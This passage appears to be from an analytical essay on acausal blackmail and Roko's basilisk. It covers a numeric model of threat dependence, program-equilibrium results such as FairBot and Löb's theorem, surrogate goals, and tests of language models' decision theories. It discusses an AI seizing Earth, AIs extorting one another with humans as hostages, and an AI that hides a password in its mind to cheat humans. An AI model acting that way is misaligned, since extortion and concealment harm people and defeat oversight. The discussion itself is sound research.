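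The same member raised a harder question about Yudkowsky's apparent suggestion that it could be rational to cooperate, in a single prisoner's dilemma, with an AI from another universe that cares only about paperclips. If knowing so little about the other agent is enough for cooperation, why is it not enough for blackmail? Yudkowsky's 2014 statement contains part of an answer. Both sides gain from cooperation if each understands the other, so both have a reason to do the work. A blackmailer's target has no such reason, because learning to tell real punishers from bluffers would only make him worth punishing. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would go to that trouble for a blackmailer.

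In an older discussion, another member of the forum tried to avoid the problem by replacing the superintelligence with an alien who owns one. A human could model the alien, whose mind is no more complicated than ours, and the alien could use the machine to watch people and punish them. One commenter replied that we know nothing about aliens and so can't predict what they will do. The member largely agreed, adding that the human would also have to model the alien's model of the human. When another commenter kept asking what the alien wanted, the member answered that it could be anything, even for you to order chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla. But the threat of punishment doesn't make someone more likely to order the flavour the alien prefers if they have no idea which one it is.

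A future AI can't send evidence back to people now, but they can leave evidence for it. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a bargain with an AI that might one day seize control of the Earth. Under the proposal, if humanity instead builds a superintelligence that shares its values, the superintelligence would simulate AIs that have seized control and reward those that leave people alive. A real AI that had seized power, unable to tell whether it was in a simulation, might then spare people to get the reward. Matolcsi writes that he published the proposal mainly so that such an AI could read it and see that some humans intend to keep their side of the bargain.

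Yudkowsky also wrote in 2014 that he knew of other obstacles to the basilisk and was withholding them in case somebody found a way round the ones he had described. The April 2026 defence of the basilisk speculates that he may be unsure of these other obstacles, or may have mentioned them only to reassure people. Nobody else can examine the obstacles he withheld, so they don't support either side.

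### How much dependence is enough

A small model can combine the preference for bluffing with the target's ignorance. The model is a new one, built to put the two objections into numbers, and comes from neither Yudkowsky nor the forum. It uses four quantities:

- G is what the AI gains if a target complies.
- c is what it costs the AI to punish a target who refuses.
- r is the chance that the target complies if the AI really punishes refusers.
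- s is the chance that the target complies if the AI does not.

An AI that really punishes gets rG on average from each target and spends (1 − r)c on punishment. An AI that only bluffs gets sG and spends nothing. The policy of punishing therefore pays only if

(r − s)G > (1 − r)c

The difference r − s is the dependence. The left side of the formula is the extra compliance the AI gets by really being a punisher, and the right side is what it loses by punishing everyone who refuses anyway. If the target only imagines the AI, and would imagine the same thing whatever the AI was going to do, then r equals s and the left side is zero. The AI then gains nothing by punishing and loses (1 − r)c, however large G is.

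The formula supports Yudkowsky's side much less when r and s differ even slightly. Suppose compliance raises the AI's payoff by 1,000,000, punishing lowers it by 1, and 1% of people would comply with a real punisher. Then punishing benefits the AI if r − s exceeds 0.99 in a million, so a dependence of about one in a million is enough.

With 100 million targets, an AI that really punishes refusal would get 1,000,000 people to comply. If an AI that is bluffing would get 999,900, the difference is 100 people. The AI gains 100 million units of value from those 100 people and loses 99 million by punishing the 99 million who refuse, so punishing leaves it slightly ahead. Those 100 people would have to be unusual, since each would comply with a real punisher but not with a bluffer. Anyone who complies because the argument is frightening would comply with either, so they are not among the 100.

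How much dependence the AI needs is determined mostly by the ratio of G to c. The table keeps r at 1%.

| Gain from compliance, as a multiple of the cost of punishing | Dependence needed |
|---|---|
| 2 (Alice and Bob) | About one in two, which is impossible when only 1% comply |
| 1,000 | About one in a thousand |
| 1,000,000 | About one in a million |
| 10²⁴ | About one in 10²⁴ |

The member who started the January 2026 thread thought the ratio of G to c would be enormous, because a superintelligence would care about tiny changes in its chance of controlling the future of a universe. But most people can do very little to bring a superintelligence into existence, which makes G smaller. Nobody has a good estimate of either number. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires dependence to be smaller than roughly c divided by G, and that fraction could be so tiny that showing dependence is small isn't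 enough.

An AI can also use fewer resources by punishing only some refusals, as the April 2026 post proposed. If it punishes one refusal in a thousand and still frightens the same people into complying, it needs only a thousandth of the dependence, so a weak link becomes easier to exploit. With no link at all, even rare punishments would use resources and gain the AI nothing, so it would lose least by never punishing anyone.

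The gap could even be negative. Roko concluded from his own argument that people should not build an AI that would punish them. If more people reason as he did when the AI really is a punisher, then r is smaller than s, and the AI loses helpers because of the policy and also uses resources to carry it out.

### Where dependence could come from

Suppose Bob first makes up his mind about whether the AI punishes people and then decides what to do. Let t be the chance that he concludes it is a punisher if it really is one, and f the chance that he concludes this if it is not. Let a be the chance that he complies once he has concluded that it punishes, and b the chance that he complies otherwise. Then

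r − s = (t − f)(a − b)

The first factor, t − f, measures how well Bob's opinion tracks the truth, and the second, a − b, measures how much his opinion changes what he does. If either is zero, so is the dependence. A terrified donor may have a large a − b, since he gives his money away when he believes in the punishment and would otherwise keep it. But if he would believe in it whether or not the AI would punish him, his t − f is zero and the AI gains nothing by punishing people like him.

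In the January 2026 thread, the member worried about the basilisk compared the human target to the predictor in Newcomb's problem. In this comparison, the AI is the person choosing boxes, and the human's thoughts about the AI are the predictor's simulation. The member granted that humans are much worse at simulation than the predictor, but did not think this ruled out the threat.

The comparison with Newcomb's problem is useful because the predictor there needs to be only barely better than a coin toss for taking one box to beat taking two. Suppose a target complies if and only if he thinks the AI is a punisher, and he identifies punishers and non-punishers with equal accuracy. If the AI gains a million times as much from compliance as it loses by punishing, he needs to be right only 50.000025% of the time for punishing to benefit the AI. Saying that humans are bad at predicting superintelligences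 is therefore not enough to show that the basilisk fails, because their guesses would have to be almost exactly as good as a coin toss.

There is reason to think Bob's guesses about the AI's policy are no better than a coin toss. A guess does better than that only if something connects it to the fact it is about, and Bob has received nothing from the AI. If his opinion comes from a blog post, it will be the same whichever policy the AI turns out to have.

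A statistical link between fear and punishment might exist without helping the AI. If societies that write a lot about vengeful machines are also more likely to build one, frightened people and AIs that punish would tend to occur together, and r would look larger than s. But if one of these AIs gave up its policy of punishing, the people who lived before it would have been no less afraid. A logical decision theory disregards this link for the same reason it permits smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Simple EDT would count the link in favour of punishing.

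### The argument over one in 10²⁴

The participant who had described the necessary mathematics also recalled an earlier argument about how small the chance of punishment could be. Someone had objected that a superintelligence might punish him even if it was unlikely to be worth doing, and asked whether it could really drive the probability below something like one in 10²⁴. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, reportedly answered, "Flatly: yes." The participant's own explanation was that a superintelligence would know the person had no way of telling whether it would follow through.

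This account is second-hand and includes none of Soares's reasoning. The participant's version of the question also conflates the chance that punishing someone would be worthwhile with the chance that the person's choice depends on the AI's policy. If Soares meant that the chance of dependence is below one in 10²⁴, a threat would not be worthwhile for the AI unless compliance were worth more than about 10²⁴ times what the AI would lose by punishing. A probability that low is an extraordinarily strong claim. It implies that among a hundred trillion planets, each with as many people as the Earth, there would be on average at most about one person whose choice depended on what the AI would actually do.

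No survey could measure anything so rare, so the number has to come from theory. One way is to multiply the odds of many separate coincidences, but the result depends almost entirely on how many are included. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* quotes Soares doing this in the debate about whether humans could bargain with an AI. He calculated that if humanity's survival needs 75 more coin tosses to come out right, only about one in 4 × 10²² possible futures contains survivors, and their resources would hardly be enough to trade for a single star for everyone else. Matolcsi thought our chances were much better than that, and that the calculation should start 200 years ago instead of now.

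The absence of any link between the AI's real policy and Bob's reasoning supports Soares's answer better than a product of guesses does. If there is no link, r − s is exactly zero, whether G is a million times c or 10²⁴ times c. The member worried about the basilisk never accepted that there is no link, and the longer defence of April 2026 is an attempt to supply one.

### Whether the logic of the threat is enough

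The supposed link rests on the April 2026 post's claim that Bob needs to understand only the AI's reasoning about punishment, which the argument for the basilisk already contains. If Bob and the AI both work through this short argument, they are like two calculators doing the same sum. His conclusion would match the AI's decision, so t would be 1 and f would be 0, and the dependence could be large.

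The post is right that one can often predict an agent without fully simulating it. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* itself quotes Andrew Critch, who argues that civilisations that cannot communicate could reach agreements through short proofs about each other, because simulations would take far more computation. If a short proof is enough, the planet-sized brain may not be necessary. But a proof about an agent needs true premises about that agent, and Bob has no source for them.

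Comparing two AIs tests the claim. The first works through the short argument, concludes that it should punish refusers, and does so. The second works through the same argument and sees that people who follow it will be afraid. It also notices that those people can't tell whether it will follow through, so it doesn't spend resources on punishing them. Bob knows only the short argument, so he reaches the same conclusion about both AIs and complies equally often with each, which makes r equal to s. The AI's reasoning may begin with the argument Bob knows and continue beyond it.

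Bob can tell the two apart only if he knows whether anything else in the AI's mind overrides the short argument. He can't learn this from the argument itself, because the answer depends on the rest of the mind, which the post says he can ignore.

The post considers an AI that goes through the reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind and then discards the result. It answers that under a logical decision theory, the same reasoning settles both what a human may correctly conclude and what the AI should do. If the AI can rationally discard the conclusion, the human was mistaken to think the reasoning sound. This seems right, but a bluffing AI wants humans to make that mistake, and each person who makes it and complies raises s as well as r. The post also suggests that an AI might be unable to consider torturing people without its thought being tied to the same thought in a human, but it gives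 no reason to believe this.

A more modest version of the rejoinder is harder to dismiss. Perhaps careful people who think about what superintelligences would do are right very slightly more often than chance, because they use some of the same logic the superintelligence will use. In the example with 100 million targets, it would be enough if 100 of them complied for that reason. Nobody has shown that such people exist, but proving that there are none would take a better theory than anyone has of how one mind's reasoning depends on another's.

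### The target as the source of the incentive

One reply in the January 2026 thread denied that there was any fact to discover about whether acausal blackmail works. People can choose to act on thoughts about it, which creates an incentive for it, or they can choose not to, as the reply recommended.

In the model, this is a claim about a − b. If Bob would refuse even when he was certain that Alice would press the button, his opinion of her makes no difference to what he does, and his dependence is zero. This would protect him even if he had read her program. In 2010, Yudkowsky had similarly described an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail, though he admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally.

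The member who had asked the question wanted to know whether people always have that choice, and later wrote that they might have to give in if the punishment were bad enough. *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay critical of Yudkowsky and Soares, describes it as standard lore in decision theory that it is sometimes better to be irrational, and gives blackmail as its first example. On that view, Bob would benefit from being the kind of person who refuses, as Parfit's man benefits from his drug, but it doesn't follow that refusing is rational for Bob as he is. Whether a rational agent can adopt a policy of refusal without such help is a separate dispute.

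People can refuse acausal blackmail without first settling the debate over decision theory. A commenter on the forum pointed out that humans follow no decision theory consistently, and that some victims of ordinary blackmail pay while others don't. To show that acausal blackmail has special power over people, someone would have to identify either a rule of reasoning that makes refusal irrational or a known weakness that makes everyone give in. The commenter did not think Roko had given a good argument for either.

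Another reply in the January thread admitted a gap in the argument that few people would make themselves targets. The argument shows that acausal blackmail would fail against most people, but someone "neurotically committed" to being a target might still be one. The worried member feared being such a person, having thought about the basilisk so deeply that refusing might no longer protect them.

The formula is more reassuring for that person than the thread was. If he thinks about the basilisk constantly but would never comply, then r and s are both zero, and an AI that punished him would use resources and gain nothing. If his fear would make him comply half the time whatever the AI was going to do, then r and s are both one half, and the AI would still be worse off for punishing him when he refuses. If he is certain to comply, the AI gets his help whether or not it would really punish refusal.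 He gives the AI a reason to punish him only if he has learned something about what it would really do, however long he has spent thinking about it.

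## The case that such threats matter only between advanced agents

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal blackmail probably doesn't work between humans and AIs. But in a comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* he wrote that he was "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed", whether or not the AI shares human values. People know too little about a superintelligence to give it a reason to punish them, but one superintelligence might know a great deal about another. Dai also thought that fully understanding the issue requires solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help.

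Yudkowsky likewise allowed in his 2014 statement that two AIs might know each other well enough to cooperate with confidence in a prisoner's dilemma. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail how that could happen. Most of their results are about cooperation, but a threatener could use the same methods.

Threats between advanced agents would matter to people even if nobody could blackmail them directly. A blackmailer could try to influence an AI that cared about people by threatening to harm them.

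### Programs that read each other

Suppose two players each write a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. In the version used in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

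In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2 points. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's CliqueBot will defect. Neither player can do better by submitting a different program, and Moshe Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), named a pair of programs with this property a program equilibrium.

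Cooperation between CliqueBots is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code that doesn't affect how it runs, the programs no longer match and both defect. The same happens if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python.

A more flexible program could simulate its opponent by running its code. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another, and neither program ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a fix by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld. In the prisoner's dilemma, his program usually simulates its opponent and copies its move, but with a small probability it cooperates without running a simulation. When two such programs play each other, each simulation has some chance of being the last, so the chain eventually stops at a program that cooperates, and each program above it copies that move.

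### How two programs can prove that they will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues took another approach with a program called FairBot. It searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects. As long as the axioms don't prove anything false, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

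Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this result is less obvious. Each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and that all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

To see why, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second one does.

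1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A, so a proof of A would make B true. In the same way, a proof of B would make A true.
2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each half separately. So if "A and B" has a proof, both programs cooperate, and "A and B" is true.
3. All of this follows from how the two programs work, so the axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove it. They therefore prove the sentence "if 'A and B' has a proof, then 'A and B' is true".
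4. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb says that whenever such axioms prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", they also prove S. So "A and B" has a proof.
5. Each FairBot can therefore find a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

Step 4 is surprising because it seems harmless to say that any statement with a proof is true. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If the axioms could prove that a proof of the hypothesis would mean it is true, then by Löb's theorem they would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if it were false. Reliable axioms therefore can't prove this about every statement, but they can prove it about the FairBots' cooperation, because the programs are written to cooperate if a proof exists.

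The argument for Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. Combining that proof with what L means gives a proof of S, and we are assuming that if S has a proof, S is true. So if L has a proof, S is true. This is what L means, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, S is true. The whole argument can be carried out from the axioms, so they prove S.

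A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch's FairBot checks only proofs of up to k characters. Two of these programs defect if k is too small but cooperate once it is large enough. This is implied by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch proved in a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. The result also covers programs that are written quite differently, as long as each one cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

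An agent that can read others' code can use it to find easy victims as well as partners. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and correct it in PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits any program that would never retaliate.

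Critch points out that each FairBot decides after its opponent has read its code, and benefits from that reading. Alice would be in the same position if Bob could read her program, but he can't, because nobody has written it yet.

### Whether a threatener can use the same methods

Suppose that Alice and Bob also submit programs. Each has two to choose from, and they choose at the same time. Bob's program reads Alice's, then pays or refuses. Alice's program then decides what to do with the button.

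| | Bob's program pays only punishers | Bob's program never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's program punishes refusal | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |
| Alice's program never punishes | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 |

Successful blackmail is a program equilibrium. If Alice punishes refusal and Bob pays punishers, she would lose $1,000 by switching to the harmless program, and he would lose $9,000 by switching to the program that never pays. It is also an equilibrium if Bob never pays and Alice never punishes, since she would lose $500 by becoming a punisher and he would gain nothing by becoming willing to pay.

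The objection that defeats Roko's basilisk does not apply here. Bob's program always pays a punisher and never pays anyone else, so the dependence is 1, the maximum. Alice never has to press the button, but she would gain nothing by bluffing, because Bob's program would detect the bluff.

Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, called a folk theorem. Roughly, programs that read each other's code can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself if the other player tried to minimize her payoff. Alice can guarantee herself $10,000 by not pressing the button. Bob can't guarantee himself anything, because Alice could press it whatever he did. Handing over $1,000 and handing over nothing therefore both meet the condition.

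Agents that can read each other's code can still reach bad outcomes. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes a theorem that the stable outcomes of the ordinary game remain stable when programs play it. For example, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, even though two FairBots would do better.

Tobias Baumann had come to a similar view of extortion in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. He considered two agents that can simulate each other perfectly and found no obvious solution. The target might refuse, and the threatener, foreseeing this, might give up. He thought it just as plausible that the threatener would commit to the threat and the target, foreseeing that, would give in. He thought it unclear which side would gain if both became better at prediction.

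If only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may have the advantage. Baumann mentions an argument that an agent who is easy to read can make commitments the other side can check. An AI that understood Bob perfectly would know if he had firmly decided never to give in, and would see no point in threatening him. Bob, who can't read the AI, would never see its commitment to punish him. He would lose this advantage if another AI that could read the first one took his place.

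It is unclear how well such an AI could read another. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind too complicated for humans to follow. It keeps its bargains with any superintelligence able to find the password and cheats everyone else. The view that blackmail matters only between advanced agents requires AIs that their equals can read but people cannot, and this AI could be one. Its equals would still have to check that it wasn't also hiding something from them.

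*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that some programs that look as if they should defect against each other actually cooperate, and it lists ten open problems. If experts can't predict what two short programs will do in a single game, they are unlikely to predict how two superintelligences would bargain. The models show that blackmail between agents that read each other is possible and stable, but not that it is likely. Its likelihood may depend on who commits first.

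### Acausal normalcy

Critch is fairly optimistic about how distant agents would treat each other, and *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes his argument at length. He starts from the usual story about two civilisations that can't communicate. Civilisation A simulates B, which is simulating A, and so on. They arrive at a deal in which A makes some paperclips, which B likes, and B gives some animals happy lives, which A wants.

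Critch objects to how much computation the nested simulations take, and points out that a short argument can refer to itself and still end, as the proof about the FairBots does. He recommends an even simpler result, Payor's lemma, which has a six-line proof. Suppose an agent will support a norm if it can prove the following about itself: "if there is a proof that I support this norm, then I support it." By Payor's lemma, the agent supports the norm, without having to simulate anybody.

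Critch also thinks the story is wrong to involve only two parties. If there are many distant civilisations, it is more efficient to work out what most of them would want than to bargain with each in turn. They could also agree on norms and refuse some kinds of trade. He calls what they would settle on "acausal normalcy", and thinks people have long been doing something roughly like this under the name of moral philosophy.

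The norms he considers most likely are about respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, and getting consent before crossing them. On a cosmic scale, a civilisation should not fill another's surroundings with copies of itself or its ideas without permission. Blackmail would presumably break a norm like this, since the blackmailer threatens to damage something that belongs to the target to control the target's behaviour.

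The logic of self-supporting arguments can't by itself show that the norms would be decent, because Payor's lemma holds for any statement. A group of agents could use it to settle on "give in to whoever threatens you" just as well as "respect each other's boundaries". To show that they would choose to respect boundaries, Critch needs a reason why most of them would prefer it.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests such a reason. Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off, so agents who don't know whether they will make or receive threats benefit on average if threats are rare. Even after learning its position, an updateless agent might ask what policy it would have chosen beforehand, when it was as likely to be a target as a threatener. If enough other agents reason the same way, its best policy may be never to extort anyone, even when it could profit. This resembles paying God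 $5 after the coin has landed heads.

The argument is weakest for the agents that people have most reason to fear. A superintelligence that is confident it will only ever be a threatener has less to gain from the norm, unless it chooses its policies as if it didn't know this. A commenter on Critch's essay similarly argued that the more powerful an agent is, the less interest it has in cooperating. Critch himself strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the norms, and he points out that people constantly break the norms they already know against hurting each other.

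### Whether the norms would protect people

The April 2026 defence of the basilisk treats acausal normalcy as one of the most important arguments against its own position. It replies that the norms might cover only agents that are fluent in this kind of reasoning. Humans aren't, so the norms might not protect them. The post compares this with how people treat other animals. We accept that animals can suffer, but we don't include them when we work out our rules, and we kill and eat them in large numbers. A superintelligence might exclude humans in a similar way.

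One answer is that a superintelligence would have a reason to support a norm that protects the weak, because there might be minds as far above it as it is above us, and it would worry about falling below a line they drew. According to the post, this is unclear, because the superintelligence might be confident that it is above every line that matters. Another answer is that a norm against causing suffering is so simple that almost any mind would arrive at it. The post's objection is that simplicity isn't enough, because if it were, every intelligent being would spend its time thinking about elementary logic.

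The objection does show that people can't rely on these norms to protect them. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* nearly concedes this when it compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, only some of whom are friendly.

But lacking the norms' protection doesn't make someone a possible target of acausal blackmail. A farmer can train a dog with threats because the dog experiences the punishments and learns from them, but resolving to punish the dog in thirty years would not influence it today. If humans are too limited to take part in the reasoning that produces the norms, they are probably also too limited to tell which superintelligences would punish them. The post assumes that people understand superintelligences well enough to be threatened by them but not well enough to be protected by the norms. A superintelligence outside the norms might still harm people out of indifference,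 but they could not have escaped that harm by complying.

People could also be harmed as hostages. If one AI blackmails another that cares about humans, the threat can work even if the humans understand nothing about it. The objection about human knowledge doesn't address this part of Dai's worry, which has led researchers to look for ways to make threats between AIs rarer or less destructive.

### Raising the price of a threat

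The most familiar way to discourage a threat is to prepare a counterthreat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Bob also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. The amount Bob loses for each dollar she loses then falls from $20 to $4.40.

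This raises how often Bob must pay for Alice to gain from punishing refusal. If he would pay a harmless Alice 10% of the time, he must now pay a punisher more than 74% of the time, instead of more than 40%. But if she makes the threat anyway and he refuses, he loses $11,000 instead of $10,000. Baumann also warns that others may not be able to tell preparations for a counterthreat from preparations for a threat.

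A target can't harm an agent it can't reach, so counterthreats are of little use against most acausal blackmailers. Baumann's other idea doesn't require the target to harm anyone.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an agent so that blackmailers will threaten that goal instead of what really matters. Baumann proposed it in *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2017). Suppose Bob entrusts his savings to an AI that decides whether to pay blackmailers. He also gives it a worthless paper certificate and designs it to treat burning the certificate as exactly as bad as losing his $10,000. Burning the certificate would cost Alice $500, the same as pressing her button.

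| What happens | Alice threatens the savings | Alice threatens the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pays | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
| The AI refuses and Alice does nothing | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 |
| The AI refuses and Alice follows through | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $9,500, Bob $10,000 |

Alice ends up with the same amount in each row, and Bob is better off in the last one. If the AI pays nine times out of ten and Alice always follows through on a refusal, she gets $10,850 on average from either threat. Bob gets $8,100 if she threatens his savings and $9,100 if she threatens the certificate, because a failed threat against the certificate doesn't harm him. The certificate doesn't prevent extortion, though, and he still does worse than the $10,000 he would have had if she had left him alone.

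Alice needs a reason to choose the certificate, so Bob could make it slightly easier to burn. He shouldn't make it much easier, because that would make threatening him more attractive.

The difficulty is that the AI must actually care about the certificate. Once Alice threatens to burn it, Bob would like the AI to refuse, since he loses nothing if she does. But if Alice expects that, she will go back to threatening his savings. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) therefore stresses that the surrogate goal must be credible, and looks for ways to make agents built on language models respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. The paper also notes that surrogate goals, unlike training an agent never to give in, don't make the threatener worse off, so she has no reason to resist them.

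Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off however the bargaining would have gone, whereas many changes to a bargaining situation are improvements only if it goes a certain way. Bob doesn't have to guess whether his AI will pay or whether Alice is bluffing, because he does at least as well in every row of the table.

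To be sure of this, he has to assume that Alice and the AI will treat the new situation as they would have treated the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) says researchers express such assumptions as "outcome correspondences", claims that if one game would end a certain way, another would end a matching way. Here, the correspondence is that the AI would pay to protect the certificate exactly when it would have paid to protect the savings. If Alice overlooks the certificate, or bargains differently because she finds the arrangement absurd, the guarantee no longer holds.

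Programs that read each other can achieve something similar without a surrogate goal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a method called renegotiation. The programs first work out how their conflict would end by default. If it would end wastefully, with Alice destroying Bob's savings at a loss to herself, they switch to an outcome that both prefer. The choice of outcome matters because, if a refusal always ended with Alice putting the button away, Bob's program would have an incentive to refuse, and Alice would not agree to renegotiate.

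All of these proposals depend on the threatener knowing how the target's AI works. Two AIs that can inspect each other might meet that condition, but an anxious person couldn't use a surrogate goal to protect himself from Roko's basilisk. He can't make himself care about a piece of paper as much as about being tortured, or prove to a future AI that he does.

### Which decision theory language models favour

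Blackmail across time, or between agents too far apart to exchange signals, also requires AIs that don't follow causal decision theory. Researchers can't test superintelligences, but they have begun testing language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions called DTBench in 2024 and found that more capable models were more likely to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Anthropic later reported the same pattern when it tested its model Claude Opus 4.7, finding that more capable models tended to favor evidential decision theory (EDT) more. The strength of the link varies by company. A recent comparison found a correlation of 0.97 among Anthropic's models and about 0.55 among OpenAI's, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

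The questions do not separate EDT very well from the logical decision theories, which matter most for acausal blackmail. Emery Cooper reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. After setting aside some questions with other problems, Cooper thought EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) give the same answer on 13 of the remaining 17. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, added the smoking lesion problem. The models took one box and chose to smoke. FDT recommends both choices, but so do the more elaborate versions of EDT.

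In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how models act rather than which theory they endorse. They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each model made the choice ten times at each level. Six of the nine always defected at 0%, became fully cooperative somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven choices out of ten, then cooperated less as similarity increased and always defected at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

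Most of these models behaved roughly as EDT recommends, but some responded to irrelevant information. Three cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude were also swayed by scores that were random noise. An agent that treats noise as evidence about another agent could be easy to bluff.

A model's answer also depends on how the question is asked. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. Yet in another informal test, Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem until the tester told it to ignore what philosophers think, after which it took only one.

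Developers can change these attitudes without meaning to. The research note describes training the model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each, two defectors got nothing, and a defector who met a cooperator gained 2 points while the cooperator lost 1. The researchers ran the model several times on each problem, scored each run's choice against the choices of the other runs, and reinforced the runs that beat the average. Whatever the others did, a run that defected scored at least a point more than one that cooperated, so the training rewarded defection.

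Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct, even in abstract discussion. On DTBench, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers designed an artificial set-up to produce the effect with few resources, and they don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

If 70 rounds of training can shift a model's views this much, the views of today's models are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would think, since it may have been trained quite differently or may have revised its own reasoning. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem also doesn't commit an agent to blackmail, because even an FDT agent gains nothing by threatening agents that never give in.

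## Whether a rational agent refuses, and who commits first

An agent that never gives in is a poor target for blackmail, but it suffers badly if somebody carries out a threat against it anyway. Decision theorists disagree about whether refusing can be rational once a threat has arrived, and about what happens when both sides are stubborn. For example, Alice can resolve to punish Bob even if he has resolved never to pay.

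### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the decision theories on a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Her predictions are always right. The victim gets a letter when the program starts.

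A victim who follows CDT compares the options he still has. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so he pays. An EDT agent also pays, because once he has the letter, refusing would be evidence that he is about to lose $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this reasoning, so she knows that both will pay if blackmailed.

An FDT agent asks what would happen if his way of deciding led him to refuse such a letter. The blackmailer's prediction depends on that same way of deciding, so she would have foreseen the refusal and never started the program, and he would not have received the letter. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him nothing, so he refuses.

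CDT and EDT agents can see the advantage of refusing, and either would pay to bind himself to it before the blackmailer made her prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an FDT agent doesn't need to bind himself, since he already acts as he would have committed to act. Even after receiving the letter, he would not want to switch temporarily to CDT, because he thinks blackmailers send letters to agents who would switch.

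*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an earlier version of the case, called counterfactual blackmail. A researcher has a virus that will crash the stock market and demands $100 million from an AI trader to prevent the crash. A crash would cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each.

### How good the predictor must be

If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, a refuser loses nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. A refuser then loses $1,000,000 in nine cases out of 10,000, or $900 on average, while a payer always loses $1,000, so refusing is still slightly better. They then say that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this looks like a slip, since that rate would cost a refuser only $110 on average. A rate of 0.11%, which would cost $1,100, would support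 their claim.

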